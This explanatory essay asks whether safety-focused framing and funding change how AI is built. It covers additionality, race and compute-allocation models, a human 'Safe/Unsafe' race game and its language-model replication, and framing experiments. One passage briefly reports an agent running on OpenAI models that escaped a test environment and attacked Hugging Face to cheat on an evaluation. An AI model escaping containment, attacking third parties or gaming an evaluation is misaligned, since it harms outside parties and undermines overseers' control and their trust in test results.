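# Does safety-focused framing and funding change how AI is built and deployed?

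## What is claimed and how it could be tested

Governments, companies and charitable funders often try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) without passing laws. They talk about harm and trust where others stress speed and victory, and they pay people to find out whether AI systems are safe. It is hard to tell whether these speeches, pledges and grants change the systems that companies build and sell, because laws, customers and accidents also influence those companies at the same time.

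### Framing

Framing is the choice of which aspect of AI to stress. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, which adds that speakers make this choice to steer the audience towards a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. Suppose a new AI model finds flaws in software faster than any human expert. Two ministers could both describe it accurately, yet one might call it a lead over foreign rivals and ask for more computers, while the other might call it a hacking tool and ask for stronger security.

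Race framing presents AI as a contest in which being first matters most. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, opens by stating that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Axios (2025) contrasted the plan with the previous administration's focus on safety. Politicians often use the race to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 article on this habit, quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating faster and avoiding European-style regulation.

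However, the same frame can serve different policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that officials under President Biden invoked the race with China to restrict exports of advanced chips, and that officials under President Trump then invoked it to justify scrapping Biden's executive order on AI. Policy reversed while the frame stayed the same, so something else must have determined the policy.

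Safety framing presents AI as a technology whose value depends on preventing harm and earning trust. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company" and flew to a summit of technology ministers in September 2026 to make that case, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

### Assurance

Assurance, a term from accountancy, is work that produces evidence about whether an AI system is safe and behaves as its makers claim. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system functions, evaluating the results against a benchmark or rule, and communicating them to whoever must decide whether to rely on the system. For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applicants. An auditor would feed it applications from equally qualified men and women, compare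 the rankings, and check any gap against a standard for what is acceptable, since without a standard the auditor could offer only an opinion. The auditor would then give the employer a report.

The goal of AI assurance is "justified trust", which Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* describes as trust with a sound and demonstrable basis. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, says assurers can be a developer's own staff, paid firms or independent researchers.

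Assurance differs from safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much safety research concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Regulation differs from both because it is compulsory. For example, if a chemistry model will explain how to make nerve gas, a safety researcher might invent a training method that makes it refuse. An assurer would then try to trick the retrained model into answering and report how often the tricks work. A regulator could forbid companies to sell a model that fails the test. The three overlap in practice, because inventing a better test is itself research, and the UK government expects regulators to use assurance to check whether companies comply with the rules.

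### The claim as a chain

The claim that safety talk and safety money change AI has four links:

1. New words or new money lead a company or government to change its priorities and budget.
2. The new priorities and budget change the safety work that people do.
3. That work changes what the company builds or releases. The company might drop a feature, delay a model or add a safeguard, which is a measure that limits what a model will do or who can use it.
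4. The changed product causes less harm than the original would have caused.

Evaluators call such a chain a theory of change. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, asks anyone who draws one up to explain how each step causes the next, state what it assumes, and look for other routes to the same outcome. All four links have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the previous one had held, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is invented, but the example shows that the result can be unlikely even when every step is plausible. Evidence also tends to be scarcer for later steps, because anyone can read a speech or a grant announcement but few outsiders see a release meeting.

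People who think safety-focused framing and funding change how AI is built and deployed argue that customers and staff reward companies known for being careful, and that funders can move researchers to new problems because researchers follow grants and salaries. Some also hold that a credible promise lets rivals slow down. This is consistent with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players of a laboratory game based their safety choices partly on their opponents' earlier actions. The same people worry that framing AI development as a race makes it less safe. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warned that great powers that believe they are in an arms race could neglect investment in safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would take time and resources away from safety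 research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

Sceptics reply that companies can easily talk about safety without acting on it, especially when they make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. A company can also relabel work it was already doing as safety work. Safety research may speed up capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more; the resulting gain in general ability is called capability spillover. People may take more risks with a safer system, which is called risk compensation. And perhaps incidents and laws, rather than talk about safety, mainly change how AI is built and deployed.

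Safety framing would first have to influence people, and there is already some evidence on whether framing does. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames, as anyone who follows the AI debate does. However, the experiments studied citizens, and a chief executive with a budget and a board might respond differently.

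The argument from customers also has a weakness. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that the public worries about only a limited range of AI risks, so people's purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks to reduce. Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputations. That gives them a reason to spend money, but mainly on the risks that would embarrass them, which may not be the most serious.

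### Additionality and the delayed model

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding or promise. The state-owned UK Infrastructure Bank (UKIB) describes it as the impact of a deal minus whatever would have happened without the bank.

An invented laboratory, Larch, shows why this is harder than it sounds. In January Larch announces a safety fund of $100 million. It plans to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, in June. In May it postpones the release to September, and newspapers credit the fund. The sum they need is:

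additional delay = delay with the fund − delay without the fund

The model was delayed by three months, but nobody can observe how long it would have been delayed without the fund. If a chip shortage would have held it up for two months anyway, the fund added one month, and if a new law would have forced the full three, the fund added nothing.

The fund also needs to be compared with what Larch would have spent anyway. If $80 million of the $100 million was already in Larch's budget under another name, only $20 million is new, and some of that may go toward hiring safety researchers away from universities. The three-month delay makes a model safer only if Larch uses the time to change something.

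Several explanations compete for credit, and each would leave different traces.

| Why Larch delayed the model | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| The safety fund | Test results that the fund paid for reached managers before the decision, and engineers then fixed the flaw |
| An incident at Larch or elsewhere | The decision came soon after the incident, and laboratories without a safety fund slowed down too |
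| A law or an official request | Letters from a regulator, or different release dates in different countries |
| Customers | Contracts or lost sales that mention safety |
| Technical or commercial trouble | Missed performance targets or slipping schedules before any safety test |
| Managers who were cautious all along | Similar delays in the years before the fund |

The last row covers the possibility that cautious managers both set up a fund and delay a model, so the two occur together although neither causes the other.

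Real events are just as ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Altman spoke about responsibility at the ministers' summit about six weeks later. If OpenAI became more careful that autumn, the attack could explain both that change and Altman's remarks.

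OpenAI also lowered its expectations for automating its own research. In October 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A later post by Altman and the company's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, expected only that AI might by then do a significant fraction of the research alongside people. The Decoder left open whether the reasons were technical or social. OpenAI could have published much the same post if it had only found the engineering harder than it hoped.

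### Separating the explanations

The most reliable way to measure additionality is to compare Larch with a laboratory that is identical except for the fund. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a guide for officials, ranks methods by how well they supply such a comparison. It ranks random allocation first, because when chance decides who gets the money, the two groups should not differ systematically in anything else. Comparisons with a closely matched group, or with a group whose results have long moved in parallel, rank next. Before-and-after studies with no comparison group rank last, because other changes could have produced the difference. Most stories about safety promises in AI are before-and-after studies of a single case.

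Suppose a second invented laboratory, Alder, has no safety fund and delays its model by two months in the same year. Subtracting Alder's delay from Larch's suggests that the fund caused one month of Larch's delay. That holds only if the two laboratories' schedules had moved together in the past. It also fails if Alder slowed down because Larch did. In that case the fund slowed Alder too, as believers in credible promises hope it would, and the subtraction would hide that effect.

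The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* describes process tracing, a method for single cases without a good comparison. The investigator looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. In a "hoop test", missing evidence badly damages an explanation, but finding it helps only a little. In a "smoking gun" test, finding the evidence strongly supports an explanation, but not finding it does little damage. A "straw in the wind" test shifts belief only slightly in either direction.

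An investigator can quantify this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The figures in this example are all invented or calculated from invented ones. The investigator starts out 30% confident that the fund caused Larch's delay.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the fund caused the delay | Chance of it if the fund did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
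|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's team tested the model before the delay (hoop test) | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| A memo from before the decision gives the team's results as the reason (smoking gun) | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| The chief executive mentions safety when announcing the delay (straw in the wind) | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |

For the memo, the calculation is (0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02), or about 0.90. The chief executive's remark is the kind of evidence newspapers usually have, but it is nearly useless here because a company would probably mention safety whatever its reasons. The method is only as reliable as the probabilities used in it. It can also mislead an investigator who assumes a single cause, when a fund and a frightening incident might each have contributed.

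### Why the record is hard to read

Qualitative comparative analysis looks for combinations of conditions that accompany success. It works best with about ten to fifty cases, according to the same annex, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. These companies are also not independent cases, because they watch one another, hire one another's staff and face many of the same governments.

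Companies choose whether to make safety promises. A company that signs a pledge or publishes a safety framework (its rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold) may have been more careful to begin with, or may have had more reason to look careful. Comparing companies that made promises with those that didn't therefore mixes the effect of the promise with differences that already existed between the companies.

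*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on 30 indicators using only information that the companies had released. As the study acknowledges, all but one of the commitments allowed companies to keep such information private, so a company could have kept its word without publishing proof. A low score may therefore mean that a company broke its commitments or that it kept them without disclosing the evidence. A rising score may likewise mean better safety work or only better publicity, and a safety campaign could plausibly produce either.

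Language is easier to measure than harm. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes software that finds race framing in news articles, blogs and social media, built partly to track whether governments and companies were becoming more competitive or more cooperative. Such a tool can show whether and when the language changed, which helps establish whether the change came before or after a decision. Harm is hardest to measure because a disaster that a safeguard prevented leaves no record, and the disasters people fear most are rare. We would therefore expect several years without a disaster from either a good safeguard or a useless one that had not yet been tested.

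## Speed and safety in models of rival developers and in a laboratory game

Mathematical models of rival AI developers can show how a change in beliefs or budgets would affect a race between them. They cannot establish what real companies do, but they show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### The original race model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, precautions slow a team down. The fastest team wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its AI causes a disaster. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

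How much safety a team gives up depends on its "enmity" (e), or how much it minds a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the model with a payoff of 1 for a firm that wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Suppose a team is narrowly behind a perfectly safe rival and could overtake by accepting a 20% chance of disaster. Overtaking is worth 0.8 and staying behind is worth 1 − e, so the team gains by overtaking whenever e is above 0.2. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins and so has no reason to give up safety, while a team with e = 1 minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

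Framing could therefore matter by changing managers' estimates of such numbers. Race framing might raise e by persuading them that a rival's victory would be terrible, and safety framing might make a disaster seem worse, even with no change in the technology. Funding, by contrast, changes what developers can afford.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. When skill matters more, the best team tends to have a comfortable lead and can give up part of it to take precautions. They were surprised to find that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows that a small cut in safety might put it ahead.

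Later modellers disagree about how information on rivals' capabilities affects risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees winning the race. The disagreement matters for assurance because a published test can show rivals how far ahead a developer is.

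### Dividing compute between performance and safety

Jensen and colleagues let each developer buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. Three equations describe the results:

- performance: p = B × Xp^β
- safety odds: s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ
- chance of winning: q = p ÷ (the sum of every developer's p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xp, Xs | Compute that the developer spends on performance and on safety |
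| B, A | How productive that compute is for performance and for safety |
| β, α | How quickly performance and safety grow as the developer adds compute |
| θ | How much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises |

The safety odds, s, are the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, not only the winner, so two developers with s = 4 have a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of avoiding one. A developer earns a prize worth 1 if it wins and nobody causes a disaster. It loses d if there is a disaster, and it pays for its compute either way.

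The parameter θ measures the trade-off between performance and safety. If θ is zero, better performance does not make safety harder. The parameter can be negative when only safe products perform well in the market, as might be true of self-driving cars.

If a funder doubles a developer's entire budget and safety keeps the same share, the safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles the output. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and a developer with odds of 4 moves from an 80% to an 83% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 1.5, the factor is 2^−0.25, or about 0.84, and the chance falls to 77%. The safety budget doubles in both cases, but in the second the system becomes more dangerous because the extra performance creates safety problems faster than the extra safety work solves them. The break-even point is θ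 = α ÷ β, which is 1 here.

Readers can therefore infer little about a company's products from its announcement that it has doubled its safety spending, unless they also know how its other spending changed and how large θ is. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ but try many values. They cite many experiments to support the relation they assume between compute and performance, but far fewer for the one between compute and safety.

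### Why helping the more cautious developer can backfire

A funder who wants safer AI might subsidise compute for whichever developer seems most careful. Jensen and colleagues tested this with two developers, one of which expected to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other did. The subsidised developer paid half price for compute. In one of their examples, subsidising the *less* cautious developer produced the safer outcome at every value of θ they tried.

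The reason is how the unsubsidised developer reacts. A subsidised cautious developer still wants to win, so it puts some of the subsidised compute into performance. Its rival, which fears disaster less, is then further behind and moves compute out of safety to keep up. Either developer can cause the disaster, so the rival's cut can outweigh any safety work the cautious developer added. If the less cautious developer receives the subsidy instead, its lead puts it under less pressure and it can do more safety work, while the cautious developer gives up little safety to catch up.

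The result depends on the model's parameters. When the modellers made safety compute ten times as productive and performance compute half as productive, subsidising the cautious developer became the better choice at high values of θ. It was also reliably better if the other developer thought safety was almost trivially easy and only the winner could cause a disaster. An enormous subsidy to any single developer made the outcome almost perfectly safe, because rivals could no longer compete and the subsidised developer could turn to safety. This last result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake would keep working to improve it after its rivals had dropped out.

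These patterns come from numerical solutions at many chosen points, not from proofs. The subsidy is also unrestricted, whereas a real funder might pay only for safety work. But if a grant replaces money the developer would have spent on safety anyway, as most of Larch's invented fund did, it frees compute for performance and acts like an unrestricted subsidy. A university or testing institute that isn't trying to win the race would be less likely to provoke a rival this way.

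### When risk compensation cancels a safety gain

The equation for safety odds also shows how much risk compensation would cancel a safety gain. Suppose new research doubles A, so that each unit of safety work achieves twice as much. If the developer changes nothing, its safety odds double. If it responds by raising performance, the gain disappears once performance has grown by a factor of 2^(1 ÷ θ), which is a doubling if θ is 1 and a 59% increase if θ is 1.5. A developer that also moves people or chips out of safety work cancels the gain with a smaller increase in performance.

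Whether developers would go that far depends on their incentives. The table below shows solutions to the equations of Jensen and colleagues for two identical developers, using invented values: α and β are 0.5, θ and B are 1, a unit of compute costs 1, each developer loses half the value of winning in a disaster, and A starts at about 11.

| What happens | Safety compute | Performance compute | Each developer's safety odds | Chance of no disaster |
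|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 9.0 | 81% |
| A doubles and nobody reacts | no change | no change | 18.0 | 90% |
| A doubles and both developers react | −26% | +29% | 13.6 | 87% |
| Both wrongly believe that A has doubled | −26% | +29% | 6.8 | 76% |
| Both come to fear a disaster twice as much | +30% | −13% | 11.0 | 84% |

In this example, the risk compensation that sceptics point to cancels about half of the improvement in the odds, but the research still makes a disaster less likely. Each developer cuts back on safety only because its system has become safer, so it would have no reason to cut back if the system became as dangerous as before.

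Assurance can do harm when people trust it too much. If a flawed test convinces both developers that safety has become twice as easy, they relax as much as if it really had, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 81% to 76%.

Capability spillover can also cancel a safety gain. The safety odds depend on A ÷ B^θ, so if θ is 1 and a piece of research doubles both A and B, developers get better performance from the same compute, but the odds of disaster don't change.

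The last row represents successful safety framing in the model. The facts stay the same, but both developers fear a disaster twice as much, so they move compute from performance to safety. The effect is modest because each still wants to win.

### Whether rivals answer caution with caution

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

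When there are more than a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so the firm may as well try to win, Dziuda explained in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss. If these models are right, safety framing could fully persuade a chief executive that AI is dangerous without slowing the company down.

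According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many.

The model gives some support to the idea that promises of caution can work. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Anthropic's safety policy, which the company hoped competitors would copy, is a real-world example of such a commitment.

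Rivals may not respond this way. Suppose two developers each have a performance of 10, and so a 50% chance of winning, and one credibly cuts its performance to 5. Its rival could also drop to 5, keep its 50% chance and spend the savings on safety. Or it could stay at 10 and raise its chance of winning to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The choice depends on how much the rival values the prize and how much it fears a disaster.

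The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, laboratories that race complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the fraction of compute used for capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partially, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. With a different prize, the rivals might not slow down at all.

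Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a finding about real laboratories. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its compute to safety but could otherwise race, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes learning about safety just 62% faster, whereas the common limit gives researchers almost four times as long to learn. Slowing down reduces the risk more partly because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because laboratories learn from studying models already in use.

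*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise suggests that faster safety research would not end a race by itself. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, and they risk disaster only when their capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. Evenly matched firms pause when slightly above the threshold but race when far above it. In one version of the model, both firms could still always race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop. Funding might therefore do more good before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

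Checking what rivals are doing could help them trust one another. However, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification of AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one firm may be about to break away, less stable.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Safety research needs chips that a company could otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger models. Two recent proposals would pace AI development and direct more effort to safety. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, a limit on which models may do research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing development and spending the extra time on safety research.

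In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked who should give up the compute. At "full speed" a laboratory devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The scenario again has an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to minimise that chance while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives.

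Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service but doesn't delay later models, while taking it from capability research delays all of them. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% extends the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, from 18 to 22.1, because research speed rises with the square root of compute and the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability appears, but it also means living with each model for longer before the next one arrives. In the baseline, the extra time for safety research has the larger effect, so taking a unit of compute from research cuts the hazard by 25% more than taking one from customers.

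Taking safety compute from customers may nevertheless cause a smaller loss than taking it from capability research. Once the takeoff period ends, the laboratory no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, and every month of delay postpones that jump. If the freed chips don't suit customers' needs, their share stays at 45% and they lose little from delay. When the customer share after the takeoff period is above 63.5%, taking the next unit of safety compute from customers causes the smaller loss. Below 63.5%, taking it from capability research does.

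Gan then gave the regulator a budget equal to 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff period. Spent at a constant rate, this budget would cut the customers' share from 45% to about 35% and raise safety's share from 5% to about 15%. Spending more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic scenario. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

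Actual spending may support the opposite conclusion. Gan calculates that when capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from research causes less delay than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip that research frees. A laboratory that does that much research can give up some of it with little delay. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers, but this can include safety work and the company's internal use of its models, so the accounts don't show that all of it goes to capability research.

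The results rest on strong assumptions. Gan takes the risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also uses the project's estimate of the risk under strict oversight to set the productivity of safety research, treating that estimate as the effect of a 12-month pause. At a tenth of that productivity, slowing capability research no longer has the advantage in reducing hazard, because the laboratory spends longer exposed to each dangerous model and learns little in that time. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and includes only one laboratory, which has no private aims, with a deadline to represent its rivals. Finally, Gan assumes that the regulator can enforce the shares of compute, which would be difficult in practice because safety research can look like capability research and can advance it.

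### The laboratory game

Companies might not behave as they do in the models. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the idea of a race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their game is based on a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers pay extra and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback.

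The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each person played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

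Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds and won would face a 40% chance of a setback. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback did not hurt the other player.

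Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

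Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was narrowly statistically significant. The comparison is weaker because the researchers ran the groups at different times instead of assigning players at random. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

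The rules may explain why risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, so above the lowest risk level both would do much better by staying safe. But a player facing a rival who always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move. Even in the 90% group, that move would carry only a 10% risk of a setback and would raise the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Because the game rewarded any lead, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally at every risk level. It is unclear whether the real AI market rewards small leads as generously.

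After the hypotheses failed, the experimenters looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe in the next round if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The rival's choice multiplied the odds by about 1.8, so someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

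This fits the belief that restraint depends on what rivals do, but the evidence is exploratory. In the regression the experimenters planned in advance, which allowed each pair of players its own baseline, the effect was less than half as large and just short of statistical significance. Each move also depends on everything earlier in the game, so the pattern may not mean that one player's move caused the other's.

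The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

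The experiment cannot show whether race framing makes people less careful, because every player saw the same framing. They all read that the two companies were competing for "technological supremacy" and chose between buttons labelled Safe and Unsafe. A direct test would give a second group the same rules and payoffs but describe the goal as earning the public's trust. The players also could not talk, make promises or check on each other, so the game did not test whether a credible promise slows a rival.

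### The same game with language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models play the game and added a sentence to the instructions about the executive in charge of each company. The sentence had six versions, which described executives ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. The rules and payoffs stayed the same.

Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most daring one increased the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano, 81.6 in Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra. The increases in the other four models tested this way fell within that range. By contrast, the human players' taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

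The human measure describes a person before the game, whereas describing an executive as daring comes close to instructing a language model how to play. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the description as an instruction rather than as evidence that a model has a stable attitude to risk. The description is also not framing in the strict sense, because it adds a fact about the executive instead of stressing a different aspect of the same facts. The researchers also wrote descriptions closer to race framing, in which the executive believed either that rivals all do better through mutual restraint or that each can gain only at the others' expense, but the large effects above come only from the descriptions of risk-taking.

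Without any description, the language models varied too much for an average to describe them well. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, and people 56%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, an adjustment the human players largely failed to make. Adding rivals did not steadily increase Unsafe play, contrary to what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. But adding players also changed the payoffs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having more rivals.

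A separate trial came closer to testing framing. Pham and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play the same game presented as eight different stories. The model never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but chose it up to about a third of the time in other stories. The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. In the same game, six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe.

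The model also did badly on the comprehension test for this trial, correctly updating the state of the game only 12.5% of the time and working out the final score 17.2% of the time. Its sensitivity to the story may therefore reflect confusion about the game rather than a change in priorities, and it is poor evidence about how an executive who understands the stakes would respond to race or safety framing.

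## Whether race and safety messages change public opinion and policy

Researchers can test whether messages about the AI race and AI safety change people's attitudes by giving randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their survey answers. These experiments can't show whether the messages change laws or products, because that would require, for example, giving different speeches to two identical parliaments.

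### Experiments that varied the message

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early test from 2019. Researchers told every American respondent that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read a version of a short news article. A nationalist version urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior security official. Two other versions warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

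Respondents then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist and Hawking articles had little effect, and no article had a clear effect on support for cooperation.

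The nationalist article may have failed because its readers had already seen race framing in the introduction. The comparison group had seen it too, so the experiment measured the effect of an extra argument, not of race framing by itself. The Musk result may be fragile, since the Hawking article gave much the same warning and had no clear effect. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so they did not treat the policies as opposites.

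Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to separating the effects of wording and content. They surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after each read a packet of articles about AI. Most read neutral explanations that described AI either in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, or in mechanical terms. The two versions had the same substance, and which one people read made little or no difference to their opinions.

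A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included these articles because Palm and colleagues (2025) had suggested that risk framing can shape perceptions of AI. Afterward, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Bayes factors measure the strength of this evidence by comparing how probable the data would be with and without a change of opinion. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm and expectations about AI replacing workers barely changed. The evidence on fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

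This was a before-and-after comparison of one group, and the second survey asked different questions about safety testing, which could explain part of the fall in confidence. Both surveys asked the same question about society, so that result is more reliable. If the fall in confidence is real, a campaign about AI's dangers could weaken public trust in the tests that assurance funders pay for.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how lawmakers behave when they receive different messages about AI. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics. Each also contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, background on the think tank. Stories increased clicks and webinar attendance by 34% and expert information increased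 them by 28%, but legislators engaged equally with the competition and ethics emails. These measures don't show how legislators would vote, but the result counts against the common assumption that politicians pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions a rival.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

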